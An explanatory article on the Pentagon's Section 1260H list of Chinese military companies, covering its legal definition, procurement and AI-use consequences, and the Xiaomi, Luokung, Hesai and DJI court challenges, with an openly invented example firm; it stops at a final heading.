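# The Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies" (Section 1260H) and the lawsuits against it

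## What the law counts as a Chinese military company, and what a listing does

The Section 1260H list is the US Defense Department's public register of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. The department, now also called the Department of War, publishes it every year under Section 1260H of the defense act for fiscal 2021. Much of the list consists of state-owned shipbuilders, aircraft makers and telephone carriers, but the June 2026 edition also includes Alibaba and Baidu, two of China's leading AI developers.

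A listing bars a company from some US government contracts and funding. A firm that sells mostly to consumers and private businesses may lose little from this, and the label itself can do more damage. Customers who hold federal contracts have reason to drop a supplier that the Pentagon has publicly tied to the Chinese armed forces. Several companies that deny any such tie have sued to get off the list.

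### How the law grew

Congress first ordered a list of this kind in 1998, when Section 1237 of the defense act for fiscal 1999 told the Defense Department to name any "Communist Chinese military companies" that operated in the United States. According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, the aim was to let Americans know whether their tax dollars were paying for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The category covered only PLA-owned or PLA-controlled companies that did commercial business, and firms that the Defense Intelligence Agency had identified in its publications.

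By 2004 Congress thought this too narrow. A House report that year, cited in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026), pointed to an overlooked "class of firms engaged in Chinese military modernization". Congress extended Section 1237 to companies linked to the PLA or a Chinese government ministry, and to companies owned or controlled by China's defense industrial base, the firms and institutes that develop and make what the armed forces use. The phone maker Xiaomi's successful 2021 lawsuit concerned this older list.

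Section 1260H started a separate list in 2021, with a new test. A company could now qualify if it was owned by, controlled by or acting as an agent of the PLA or another body under the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party organ that commands the armed forces. It could also qualify as a "military-civil fusion contributor". Military-civil fusion is the Chinese state policy of joining civilian industry and research to military development. The Department of Defense says the PLA uses this policy to acquire advanced technology from companies, universities and research programs that "appear to be civilian entities". If so, a test of ownership alone would miss many of the firms that supply this technology, which is the best argument for a broad definition.

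In December 2024 Congress broadened the definition further, with amendments that took effect on December 23. Many of the June 2026 listings are based on wording those amendments added.

### The definition, step by step

Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026), a law firm's briefing, splits the definition into two parts. The first part is easy to meet: the company must operate in the United States, directly or indirectly, and must provide commercial services, manufacture, produce or export. The second requires the company either to have ties to certain Chinese state bodies or to qualify as a contributor.

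The ties can take several forms. A state body may own or control the company, directly or indirectly. The company may act as that body's agent, officially or not. Or it may be "affiliated with" the body. In 2021 the relevant bodies were the PLA and the other organizations under the Central Military Commission. Congress lengthened the roster in 2024, and it now takes in the police, the Ministry of State Security and three government agencies that recur throughout the lawsuits:

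- MIIT, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology;
- SASAC, the commission that supervises firms owned by the central government;
- SASTIND, the administration that coordinates research into weapons, nuclear equipment and aviation.

Affiliation matters most for private companies, because they can be affiliated without having any state shareholders. Congress defined "affiliated with" as "in close formal or informal association". The phrase "affiliated with" entered this part of the test only with the 2024 amendments. The definition appears to date from then too, because "Chinese military company" was the first defined term in the 2021 text and is second in the amended text, after "affiliated with". MIIT also regulates China's telecoms and internet industries, so a large Chinese technology company can hardly avoid dealing with it. Whether those dealings count as affiliation therefore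 depends largely on how close they are, and Congress gave no measure of closeness.

There are more ways to qualify as a contributor. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Defense Issues Updated Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List*, another law firm's guide, counts eight groups of contributors in the amended text. The table sets out the main grounds, with examples from the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), the official publication of the June 2026 list.

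| Ground for contributor status | In the law since | Companies listed on this ground in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly receiving Chinese government aid through military industrial planning | 2021 | Autel Robotics |
| Affiliation with MIIT | 2021 | Alibaba, Baidu |
| Presence in, or affiliation with, a military-civil fusion enterprise zone | 2021 | BOE, BYD |
| Affiliation with SASAC or the PLA | 2024 | Norinco Group (SASAC), Aerospace CH UAV (PLA) |
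| Selection as a "Single Champion" | 2024 | EVE Energy |

Holding a military production license also counts, as does advertising on military procurement platforms, and the Secretary may add other entities he deems appropriate. Since 2024, the label can also extend to other companies in a corporate group through ownership. Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms to 1260H* (2026) explains that a parent that owns at least half of a Chinese military company becomes one too, and Hogan Lovells read the clause as also covering subsidiaries that are at least half owned by such a company.

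Under the state-aid ground, the department has counted an official title as aid. The only aid in its printed justification for listing Autel Robotics, a drone maker, is the company's designation as a "Little Giant", a title that the Chinese government gives to specialized smaller firms. In January 2024, before the statute mentioned such titles, the department listed AMEC, which makes equipment for chip factories, over a manufacturing "Individual Champion" award that MIIT had given one of its products in 2019. AMEC sued that August, arguing that the award recognized its manufacturing and had no military connection, and the department withdrew the designation. That December, Congress added "Single Champion", apparently another translation of the same title, to the statute.

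An invented company shows how far this reaches. Tall Pine Bearings, of Changsha in Hunan province, makes precision bearings for washing machines and electric cars. Its founders own all the shares, and it has never sold anything to the PLA. It runs a sales office in Ohio, which is enough to meet the first step. Tall Pine then applies to MIIT for the Single Champion title. According to *Hunan Adds 22 National Manufacturing Single Champion Enterprises* (People's Government of Hunan Province, 2025), the title goes to manufacturers with leading technology and a high global market share in one product segment, and Hunan alone has 94 of them. Tall Pine wins the title, which comes with a grant, and moves into a cheap new building in a military-civil fusion enterprise zone. The department could now list it as a contributor because of either the title or the address. It could also try to argue that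 the application and the grant amount to a close association with MIIT.

Judges have not settled whether that would be enough. Congress defined the whole phrase "military-civil fusion contributor" by its list of grounds, so perhaps any company that fits one of them is automatically a contributor. Or perhaps the department must separately show that the company contributes to the defense industrial base. A trial judge took the second view in the case of the sensor maker Hesai. In the drone maker DJI's case, *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the federal appeals court known as the D.C. Circuit assumed the same without deciding it, because both sides agreed on it. Under the second view, the department would still have to explain what Tall Pine's bearings do for China's arms makers.

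### The yearly list and its consequences

The Secretary of Defense must revisit the list at least once a year until the end of 2030, using "the most recent information available". He sends a classified and an unclassified version to the armed services committees of Congress and publishes the unclassified one in the Federal Register. Since the 2024 amendments, he must also publish a justification for each company. Alibaba's two-sentence justification is that it is indirectly affiliated with SASAC and that it is a contributor because of its affiliation with MIIT. The notice gives no facts to support either statement.

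Section 1260H does not expressly give companies the right to advance notice or to answer the evidence before the department decides. Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, acknowledged this but held that the Constitution entitled Hesai to both. After publication, a company can ask the department to reconsider. According to Hogan Lovells, the company must submit evidence that the basis for the listing was insufficient or that the circumstances have changed.

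In 2021 a listing had no immediate legal consequence, but Congress has since attached penalties to the list through other statutes. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) wrote in June 2026 that the list creates no "prohibitions or market exclusions", which is true only of Section 1260H read alone. The first of the penalties limits the Defense Department's own purchasing. Since June 30, 2026, the department may not sign or extend a purchasing contract with a listed company or a firm it controls. From June 30, 2027, the ban also covers other suppliers' goods and services that include a listed company's products. Kobes, Townsend and colleagues (2026) note in *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* that implementing rules may or may not cover subcomponents. This determines how far down the supply chain a contractor with several tiers of suppliers must search.

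The restriction on AI took effect earlier, on January 17, 2026. Contractors may not use AI developed by a listed company when performing a Defense Department contract unless the Secretary grants a waiver. A waiver applicant must show that it has no reasonable alternative and has dealt with the risks. Kobes and colleagues observe that the addition of Alibaba and Baidu in June 2026 made this rule much more burdensome.

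Other agencies also face restrictions. The Department of Homeland Security's appropriations acts bar it from spending federal funds on procurement contracts, grants or loans for listed companies. The Department of Energy may not give them certain grants, contracts and loans.

The lobbying rule affects listed companies through the firms that lobby for them. The Department of War's *Section 851 Implementation* describes a covered lobbyist as a firm that represents both a company on the list and a department contractor, or the contractor's parent or subsidiary. A contractor with such a lobbyist risks losing new contracts, renewals and extensions. The department added the rule to its contracting terms, effective June 29, 2026. A lobbying firm with defense clients therefore has a strong reason to turn listed companies away, even when their business is unrelated to that of its defense clients.

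The BIOSECURE Act, part of the defense act for fiscal 2026, is the larger threat to drug and biotechnology companies. It requires the White House budget office to publish a first list of "biotechnology companies of concern" by December 18, 2026. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's reading of the act, a company on the Section 1260H list meets one condition for inclusion but must also be involved in biotechnology equipment or services. Kobes and colleagues expect the restrictions to take effect by June 2027. Federal agencies will then be barred from buying from a company of concern or contracting with anyone who uses its services to perform a federal contract. The restrictions also apply to grant money. A university laboratory or an American drug maker could therefore lose federal work because of its choice of supplier.

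A Section 1260H listing is not a financial sanction. It does not freeze the company's assets or, by itself, stop Americans from trading with the company or buying its shares. Americans may not buy or sell the publicly traded securities of companies on a separate Treasury Department list of "Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies". Kobes and colleagues think that a Section 1260H listing makes a Treasury listing more likely. They also treat a Section 1260H listing as a red flag for exporters, who must check whether the company is a military end user before they send it goods under US export controls.

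### How a court reviews a listing

A company that challenges its listing usually relies on the Administrative Procedure Act, under which courts set aside agency decisions that are unlawful, "arbitrary" or "capricious". The judge checks whether the department considered what Congress wanted it to consider, whether its explanation fits the evidence, and whether it rationally connected the facts to its decision. The judge does not make a new decision about whether the company belongs on the list.

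The Pentagon's factual findings must rest on "substantial evidence", meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate to support the conclusion. In the DJI ruling, Garcia stressed that this threshold "is not high" and that a court will uphold a finding even if it might have reached a different one. National security further lowers the company's chances, because judges give the government great deference on the risks of military-civil fusion and on what a company's ties to the Chinese state signify. The 2024 amendments also let the government show classified evidence to the judge without showing it to the company.

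A company challenging its listing can still invoke the Chenery rule, named after Supreme Court decisions of the 1940s. Under this rule, a court judges an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision. Neither the government's lawyers nor the judge may supply better reasons later. The court also normally looks only at the administrative record, which is the material the agency had when it decided.

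Suppose the department lists Tall Pine because of a research partnership with a navy laboratory, but the source it cites describes a different company. If the department never relied on Tall Pine's Single Champion title, its lawyers cannot defend the listing by citing the title, even though the title might have been enough. The department can still make a new decision based on the title. If it had given the title as an independent reason from the start, Tall Pine would have had to defeat that reason too.

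Such a case can take years, so companies often ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends the listing while the case goes on. To get one, a company must show that it will probably win and that it faces harm a later victory could not repair. The judge also weighs the interests of both sides and the public. Lost sales do not ordinarily count as irreparable harm, because a winning plaintiff can recover damages. But the federal government is generally immune from damages claims, so a listed company can cite lost business as irreparable harm if the losses are certain, imminent and large.

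## 2021: Xiaomi wins because the evidence was thin

Xiaomi won its case under the older law, Section 1237. Unlike a Section 1260H listing, its designation under that law threatened to cut it off from American investors. On November 12, 2020, President Trump issued Executive Order 13959, which barred Americans from trading in the publicly traded securities of any company on the Section 1237 list. The order's premise was that China compels civilian companies to support its armed forces, and that these companies raise money from American investors. An amendment of January 13, 2021 also required Americans to sell these securities within a year of the company being added to the list.

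The Defense Department had neglected the list for two decades. *Alternate Realities* (Hawes and Li, 2023), a critical study of the sanctions, says the department acted only after four members of Congress from both parties complained in 2019 that it had never used its power to list companies. The department named 20 companies in June 2020 and 15 more by the end of the year. It added Xiaomi on January 14, 2021, in the last week of Trump's term.

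Xiaomi sued on January 29. On March 12, three days before the trading ban was to take effect, Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia granted a preliminary injunction. The law firm Steptoe's *OFAC FAQs Confirm the Suspension of the Restrictions on Xiaomi’s Securities* reports that the Treasury then confirmed that Americans could keep trading Xiaomi's securities. Most of what follows comes from Contreras's opinion, *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021).

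On May 20, Xiaomi and the U.S. Department of Defense filed a *Joint Proposed Order* (2021) to end the case. The order adopted the reasons in the March opinion, held that designating Xiaomi was inconsistent with the Administrative Procedure Act, and cancelled the designation.

### The two-page memo

The department gave no reasons when it published Xiaomi's name. It produced the memo behind the decision only during the lawsuit. The memo was two pages long and rested on two facts from Xiaomi's 2019 annual report. One was a five-year plan to invest in 5G and artificial intelligence, technologies that a Pentagon report had called essential to modern military operations. The other was an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics" award that China's industry ministry, MIIT, had given to Lei Jun, Xiaomi's founder and chief executive. The memo described MIIT as a body that helps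 manage military-civil fusion.

Contreras did not dispute that 5G and AI have military uses, but he said that they were fast becoming standard in consumer electronics, that Xiaomi's main competitors already sold phones with both, and that a phone maker without them would soon have obsolete products. He was troubled that the department's logic had no limit. If investing in these technologies were enough, the department could list any Chinese company whose technology had an alternative military use, and perhaps even American technology companies with Chinese subsidiaries.

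The award was also weak evidence. More than 500 entrepreneurs had received it since 2004, including the heads of an infant formula company and a well-known chili sauce brand. A local district nominated Lei, and a committee of officials from several ministries, not MIIT alone, selected him. These details came from a declaration by Bin Lin, Xiaomi's other controlling shareholder and a plaintiff in the case, filed after the department had made its decision. The government did not oppose the filing. Even without the declaration, the memo was incomplete because it did not explain what Lei's award had to do with the Chinese military.

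At the hearing, the government's lawyer argued that the two facts together were sufficient. Contreras disagreed, finding that even together they did not show a tie between Xiaomi and the armed forces or a ministry.

Contreras also faulted the memo's reasoning. It recited the legal criteria, gave the two facts and concluded that "Xiaomi meets the criteria", without explaining how the facts met them. It also misquoted Section 1237, which it did not name. According to the memo, a company qualified if it was "affiliated with the PRC defense industrial base". Under the law, a company qualified through that base only if an entity affiliated with it owned or controlled the company. Contreras was willing to treat the misquotation as a clerical error, but it was a serious one because it removed the requirement of ownership or control, which Xiaomi plainly did not meet.

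This is why the designation failed even under a deferential standard. Contreras accepted that he owed the government extra deference and could not overturn a choice between "two fairly conflicting views" of the evidence. But courts defer to judgments that an agency has made and explained, and the department's memo did not explain why a ministry's award to a chief executive signified cooperation with the military. If it had, Contreras would have had to give that explanation weight.

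### What "affiliated with" meant

Section 1237 covered companies "owned or controlled by, or affiliated with" the People's Liberation Army or a Chinese government ministry. The US government did not argue that the army or a ministry owned or controlled Xiaomi, so the dispute was over affiliation. Lei and Lin held three-quarters of the voting rights, and according to the evidence before the court, both were businessmen with no military or government post.

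The government took its definition of "affiliated" from dictionaries. Under that definition, a company could be affiliated with the military if the two had a "common purpose" or "shared characteristics", or if the company was "closely associated" with the military, typically in a subordinate position. Xiaomi proposed a narrower definition, under which a company is affiliated with another that effectively controls it, or with others under the same ownership or control.

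Contreras adopted Xiaomi's definition of "affiliate". The Defense Department's own regulations defined the term in much the same way, as did many federal statutes and court decisions, and a federal appeals court had recently rejected the "closely associated" definition in another context. He was also concerned that the government's definition would be far broader than the neighboring terms, "owned or controlled". Under the narrower definition, the statute did not cover Xiaomi, so the department had exceeded its authority as well as failed to prove its case.

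This was the most contestable part of the opinion. If "affiliated with" means little more than "effectively controlled by", it adds little to a law that already covers control, and courts usually try to give each phrase in a statute a meaning of its own. One of the authorities Contreras cited, a Justice Department legal opinion, is also less favorable to Xiaomi than he suggested. It describes affiliates as having "a close association, such as when" they are under common ownership, so common ownership is an example, not a requirement. But Xiaomi did not need to win this argument, because Contreras's findings on the missing explanation and the thin evidence did not depend on it.

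### The harm to Xiaomi and the security interest

Xiaomi also had to show irreparable harm, and Contreras found that the label itself caused it. The executive order had described listed companies as helping China to "directly threaten the United States homeland", including with weapons of mass destruction. An appeals court had found irreparable injury when the government made a ham producer label its product "imitation ham", and Contreras could not see how Xiaomi's label was less damaging.

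Xiaomi also suffered large financial losses. By February 16 its shares had fallen 9.5 percent, erasing about $10 billion in market value, while its peers' shares had risen. The index company FTSE Russell was dropping the stock. A major European customer had withdrawn from a planned partnership, and two senior recruits had turned down jobs because of the listing. The government replied that Xiaomi could raise capital outside the United States. But American markets had supplied a third of its financing in 2020, and it would have had to replace roughly $1.5 billion in 2021. Much of this harm came from the investment ban, so a company on the Section 1260H list, which carries no such ban, cannot claim it.

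In weighing the public interest, the judge acknowledged that national security is a compelling interest in general, but was "somewhat skeptical" that this case involved it. The government's lawyer had conceded that the government could not identify any transfer of technology from Xiaomi to the Chinese state. This concession weakened the case for a designation meant to stop Americans from financing China's military modernization.

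Contreras also noted that Section 1237 had gone unused for almost twenty years until a burst of listings at the end of the Trump administration, and he took this as a sign that the list was not critical to security. That inference is weak because Congress had ordered the department to publish the list, and the lawmakers who complained in 2019 thought that by not publishing it, the department was neglecting a growing threat.

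### Luokung's deals with the state

On May 5, 2021, Judge Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia granted a second injunction, this time in *Luokung Technology Corp. v. Dept. of Defense*. Luokung makes mapping and location software, and the department made a fuller case against it than against Xiaomi. It cited five pieces of evidence, including agreements with Chinese government bodies, state-owned firms and Huawei to promote the use of geographic data in areas such as city planning and agriculture. Luokung had actual dealings with the Chinese state, whereas the memo on Xiaomi cited only an award. According to Hawes and Li, the judge found that the evidence showed at most that Luokung sold or might one day sell products to entities with state ties, as Apple does, and did not show "effective control". This ruling depended more on the narrow reading of "affiliated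 with" than the Xiaomi ruling had, because a contract with a ministry could well count as a close association under a broader reading.

### The limits of the precedent

The March ruling decided only that Xiaomi would probably win. The May order made Contreras's view a final holding for Xiaomi, but the parties had agreed to that order, so the government never challenged the reasoning on appeal. Rulings by one trial judge do not bind another. Morrison Foerster's *U.S. Court Blocks Trump-Era Designation of Xiaomi as a Chinese Military Company* (2021) cautioned within a week of the injunction that the decision was "not necessarily a bellwether".

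Contreras held that military usefulness alone did not make a company a "Communist Chinese military company" under Section 1237, and that the department had shown nothing more. He did not find that Xiaomi's technology had no value to the Chinese military. The final order sent the matter back to the department and did not bar it from designating Xiaomi again on better evidence.

Defenders of broad executive discretion thought even this standard was too strict. The Federalist Society's *Injunctions Highlight Challenge Targeting China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, an essay published soon after the rulings, points out that Chinese law requires private companies to advance the state's military and economic goals. Companies with three or more Communist Party members must also accommodate a party organization. Outsiders can seldom see how far the party directs a particular firm, so the essay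 warns that requiring substantial evidence could hinder the listings Congress wanted. It suggests a lower standard, "reasonable cause to believe", which the Commerce Department uses for its export blacklist. Some agencies already took a broader view of Beijing's influence than Contreras did. *The Xiaomi States*, an analysis by the law firm Linklaters, cites the Federal Communications Commission, which looked beyond formal ownership to the control the Chinese government can exert over commercial companies.

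The point about secrecy is sound and justifies giving the department some latitude in drawing inferences. The argument from Chinese law goes too far. If a duty that applies to every Chinese company were enough, the department could list all of them, and the list would no longer show which companies were linked to the military. Secrecy also cannot excuse the Xiaomi memo, in which the department failed to explain the evidence it did have.

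Critics saw a wider pattern of carelessness. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepted some security concerns about China as legitimate but argued that the Trump administration had invoked national security arbitrarily and sometimes as cover for protectionism. Hawes and Li point out that the department misspelled Luokung's name and took two months to correct it. It also named the parents of three state telephone carriers but omitted their publicly traded subsidiaries, which left investors unsure whose shares they could buy. Hawes and Li also treat President Biden's removal of 15 companies in June 2021 as a tacit admission that they had never belonged on the list. That argument is less convincing because Biden had also changed the criteria for listing.

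Biden's order moved the investment ban to the Treasury's list and dropped affiliation as a ground for listing. A company could now be listed only if it operated in China's defense or surveillance technology sectors, or was linked by ownership or control to a company that did. Luokung was not on the new list, and it dropped its suit that June, according to Law360's *Luokung Technology Corp. et al v. U.S. Department of Defense et al* (2021).

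For the Pentagon's list, Congress defined affiliation more broadly than Contreras did. Section 1260H was already law when he ruled. Its original text, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025) reproduces, counted "research partnerships and projects" as affiliation with MIIT. Contreras's definition would fit that clause badly, because a research partnership involves no ownership or control. In 2024 Congress broadened the law further by defining affiliation as a "close formal or informal association", which is almost the same as the dictionary definition the government had relied on unsuccessfully in 2021.

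Under Contreras's reading, the invented bearing maker Tall Pine could not have been an MIIT affiliate, whatever grants or titles it had accepted, because its founders own all the shares. Congress has since removed that defense, but it did not adopt the lower standard of proof that the Federalist Society essay had suggested, so the department must still support its findings with substantial evidence.

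## 2024 to 2026: Hesai and DJI lose in the trial court and partly win on appeal

Hesai, a Shanghai company whose parent trades on Nasdaq, makes lidar sensors, which use laser pulses to build a three-dimensional picture of their surroundings. The sensors go mainly into driver-assistance systems and self-driving vehicles. The Defense Department put Hesai on the Section 1260H list on January 31, 2024, and the company sued in May.

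At first the department gave a single ground for listing Hesai, affiliation with China's industry ministry, MIIT. It made no separate finding that Hesai contributed to the Chinese defense industrial base because it thought the law required none. In September, after press reports that government lawyers doubted they could win, the department asked the court to postpone a hearing eleven days away, saying it had new information. On October 15 it took Hesai off the list and immediately put it back on, this time on four grounds: affiliation with MIIT, state aid, a presence in military-civil fusion enterprise zones, and advertising on military procurement platforms. It also found that Hesai contributed to the defense industrial base.

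The relisting greatly strengthened the department's case, because its lawyers could not have added the new grounds in court. Both sides agreed that any one of the four grounds would make Hesai a military-civil fusion contributor, so Hesai now had to defeat all four.

Judge Paul Friedman of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the department in Hesai's lawsuit on July 11, 2025. He decided only the enterprise-zone ground and left the other three open. Hesai had built or planned development centers in two zones, in Chongqing and Shanghai's Jiading district. The department's evidence about the zones came from Chinese sources. A local government document listed joint military and civilian innovation among the Chongqing zone's key tasks, and an article described a new "civil-military integration" alliance in Jiading.

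Hesai replied that the military work in Jiading belonged to a single industrial park, where it had no premises. But only 14 of the alliance's 24 projects were in that park, so Friedman thought it reasonable to infer that the rest of the zone was involved too. Hesai also argued that the result would be absurd, because companies such as Amazon Web Services, Volvo and Qualcomm would qualify on the same basis. Friedman answered that Congress had written "residing in", so an address in the zone was enough for this part of the definition. Volvo would fall outside the full definition only if it did not contribute to the defense industrial base.

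### Whether contributing is a separate requirement

Section 1260H covers a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". The department argued that the last six words added nothing, because a company that fits one of the listed grounds contributes by definition. Friedman rejected this reading because it would have left half of the phrase without effect.

The wording of the definition gives the department's reading some support. But that reading would let the department list a bakery for having an address in certain industrial districts, which is hard to reconcile with a list of military companies.

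Friedman then had to decide how much a company must contribute. Hesai wanted to limit the category to firms that supply the Chinese government or military for defense purposes. The department wanted to include any maker of "dual-use" products, which have both civilian and military uses. Friedman thought Hesai's version was too narrow for a law about military-civil fusion, and the department's was too broad because almost any product has some possible military use. He chose a test in between, under which a company contributes if it makes a product or technology with "substantial military application", even if the Chinese military neither buys nor uses that company's version.

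This is less of a limit than it seems, because the result depends on the technology's capabilities and hardly at all on the company's conduct. Hesai's chief executive had sworn that its lidar was never "designed for, evaluated for, or validated to military specifications". Friedman found that this did not contradict the decision, since the department had never claimed otherwise. Xiaomi's work on 5G and AI might well have passed the same test. The products of Tall Pine, the invented bearing maker, might well pass too, if the department could show that tanks and aircraft depend on precision bearings like these.

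### The evidence against Hesai

The public evidence that Hesai contributed was thin. One source, a commercial database's profile of the company, did not contain the word "military". Another, an article on an optics website, discussed a laser found in some lidar products but did not mention Hesai. The department's lawyer conceded that the finding depended mainly on an article from the news site Defense One. That article covered lidar's military uses, particularly in autonomous vehicles, and Hesai's gains in the market. It also briefly suggested a connection between Hesai and CETC, a company founded to supply electronics to the PLA.

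Friedman gave some weight to two lidar projects that Hesai carried out with Chinese government agencies between 2017 and 2021, because both agencies promote military-civil integration. Hesai also hurt its own case by pointing out in its submission that lidar from an American competitor, Ouster, appeared to have ended up on modified Russian or Chinese military vehicles. Friedman took this as confirmation that armies use the technology.

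The Defense One article was missing from the original administrative record. The department blamed an administrative error and added the article three weeks after Hesai filed its brief. Friedman called the omission "perplexing" but accepted the article because it supported a claim already in the department's decision, that lidar has substantial military uses. This was generous, since the finding was mostly based on that article. Still, the department had stated a reason and connected it to the legal test, which it had failed to do with Xiaomi. Friedman also deferred to the department's expertise in military technology, and on that basis he found the evidence sufficient.

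Hesai also argued that the department violated the Constitution by relisting it without warning it or letting it answer the evidence. Friedman did not decide whether Hesai had a right to either. He held that any violation was harmless because Hesai had sent the department two letters in the spring of 2024 and did not say what else it would have submitted.

### DJI loses on one ground out of four

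DJI, a drone maker based in Shenzhen, sells to hobbyists, businesses and public bodies such as fire departments. The Defense Department first listed it in October 2022, then denied its petition for removal and listed it again in January 2024. DJI sued that October, and the department listed it again in January 2025. On September 26, 2025, Friedman upheld the January 2025 listing but rejected three of the department's four grounds (*SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025).

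The department claimed that the Chinese state owned DJI through three state investment firms. Friedman found enough evidence that one of them, Chengtong, still held some shares, but the department did not know how many. He read "owned" together with the neighboring words "controlled" and "beneficially owned", and concluded that ownership requires some control over the company. Judge Contreras had taken a similar view of the older law in the Xiaomi and Luokung cases. A stake of unknown size did not show control, and the department had no other evidence of it, such as Chengtong taking part in running DJI. Friedman did not say how large a stake would be enough.

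To show that DJI was affiliated with MIIT, the department cited a DJI employee, also a university professor, who had led part of an MIIT research project until 2022. It also cited DJI's work with the ministry on a national safety standard for civilian drones. Both sides agreed that affiliation meant a close relationship. Friedman thought the employee's project showed little about DJI itself, and that a single past collaboration on standards did not amount to a close relationship. But he did not require the relationship to be military.

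The department lost on the enterprise-zone ground through carelessness. In its report, it implied that DJI's new headquarters was in Xi'an, when it is in Shenzhen, more than 1,000 miles away. It also confused two different zones in Xi'an. The only remaining evidence was DJI's 2019 announcement that it intended to build a research center in one of them. DJI did rent an office in that zone and had admitted this in its original complaint, but Friedman could not count the admission because the department had not put it in the record.

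State aid was the ground for listing DJI that Friedman accepted. The National Development and Reform Commission, an economic planning agency with a role in defense mobilization, had recognized DJI as a "National Enterprise Technology Center". DJI objected that makers of dishwashers and sausages hold the same title. Friedman replied that the aid need not have a military purpose, as long as it came through science and technology efforts begun under China's military planning apparatus. A sausage maker could still contest a listing under the separate requirement that a company contribute to the Chinese defense industrial base.

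DJI could not see why the department thought it contributed, because the department had blacked out its entire explanation as classified. Law360's *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense et al* reports that Friedman said at the July hearing that he might need to see the classified reasoning. He ruled without it, relying on public evidence that forces in the war between Russia and Ukraine had modified DJI drones to carry small explosives. He wrote that DJI's policy against combat use was irrelevant because it did not change what the technology could do.

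In a statement after the ruling, DJI (2025) said that the court had rejected most of the department's allegations and confirmed that DJI had no ties to the military. The first claim is fair, but the second overstates the ruling, because Friedman held only that the evidence in the department's record failed to prove certain ties.

### The appeals court sends back DJI's missing explanation

DJI appealed, and on August 14, 2026, a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit rejected three of its four arguments. Garcia, writing for the panel, upheld the finding that DJI was receiving state aid. The public evidence was one article from a Shenzhen business-finance website. According to the article, DJI was one of 1,636 National Enterprise Technology Centers, which receive tax benefits and cash subsidies of 5 million to 15 million yuan (roughly $700,000 to $2 million).

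DJI did not dispute that it held the title or that the title made it eligible for such benefits, but it argued that nothing showed it had received any. Garcia thought the department could reasonably infer that it had. The article described benefits that the centers enjoy, not ones they might apply for, and it listed many other subsidies that DJI had sought and received. DJI's lawyers wrote in their brief that it had never received any aid through the title, but a lawyer's assertion is not evidence. The inference is plausible, but it also shows how little evidence the department needs, since it won this point without publicly identifying a single payment to DJI under the program.

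DJI also asked why the department had not listed Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell, which it said held the same title and made products with military applications. Garcia noted that the administrative record contained no such facts about them. Even if DJI was right, the precedents it cited concerned agencies that had decided similar cases differently without explaining why, and there was no sign that the department had ever considered the three companies. He wrote that DJI's rule would have the department "scouring the earth" for similar firms before it could list anyone. His reasoning leaves the department considerable freedom to choose which companies to list.

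DJI won on the blacked-out explanation. Friedman had filled the gap with facts from other parts of the report and arguments from the government's brief, which the Chenery rule forbids. Garcia pointed out that the classified reasoning might have nothing to do with those facts. The court could not tell whether the department had relied on the explosives on DJI drones, though they may be good evidence of military usefulness. The panel declined the government's invitation to read the classified material itself and sent the case back to Friedman, who may now examine the material and decide whether DJI or its lawyers get access.

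Garcia only assumed that contributing is a separate requirement, because the department accepted this in DJI's case after arguing the opposite against Hesai. If the department returned to its earlier position in another case and won, proof of state aid would be enough, without any proof that the company contributes.

### Hesai wins the right to answer first

Four days later another panel of the D.C. Circuit reversed Friedman's judgment against Hesai. Garcia again wrote the opinion, which concerned only the constitutional complaint. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking a person's liberty or property without due process, and corporations count as persons for this purpose. Damage to reputation alone does not trigger that protection. Under the "stigma-plus" test, the plaintiff must also show either that the government has taken away a benefit to which the plaintiff has a legal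 right, or that the stigma is severe enough to broadly prevent the plaintiff from pursuing its trade.

Hesai relied on the loss of a legal right. The theory goes back to a 1971 Supreme Court case about a police chief who posted notices in a town's liquor stores forbidding them to sell to a named woman. The notices shamed her and took away a right that other residents had. Garcia saw the same combination in Hesai's case, because the government did not dispute the harm to Hesai's reputation, and federal statutes automatically exclude listed companies from certain contracts, grants and loans.

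The government objected that Hesai had not named any contract or grant it wanted. Garcia answered that being excluded from consideration was itself the injury. In the 1971 case, the Supreme Court had not asked whether the woman intended to buy a drink.

The department therefore had to notify Hesai before making the listing final, show it the unclassified material it planned to use, and give it a meaningful opportunity to respond. Garcia took these requirements from cases about the State Department's list of foreign terrorist organizations, in which a chance to reply in writing had been enough. The government can postpone the process if it shows a specific need, and it argued that companies with advance warning might spin off assets or conceal their owners. But it did not explain how this applied to Hesai, a publicly traded company that was already on the list and so knew of the department's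 interest. The argument may be stronger against a privately held firm facing its first listing.

Garcia also rejected Friedman's conclusion that the error was harmless. Hesai did not have to prove that its reply would have changed the outcome. When an agency skips a required procedure entirely, a court cannot call the error harmless if its effect is at all uncertain. Hesai's spring letters did not remove that uncertainty, because the October decision contained grounds and evidence that the original did not.

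DJI's dispute over ownership shows what a timely reply might achieve. During the lawsuit, a DJI executive swore that Chengtong had stopped being an investor in June 2023 and that another of the three state firms had never been one. The third, she said, had only been a passive investor in a fund managed by an American company. Friedman could not consider her statement because it was outside the administrative record. But he wrote that if ownership had been the only basis for the listing, DJI would have had a strong argument that the lack of notice had harmed it.

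Hesai won only on procedure. The panel did not rule on the evidence, so it neither approved nor rejected the test of substantial military application. It left the October 2024 listing in place while the department repeats the process, as the court had done in the terrorism cases. Removing that listing would have achieved little, since the department had named both Hesai and DJI again in June 2026.

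### Why DJI lost the same argument

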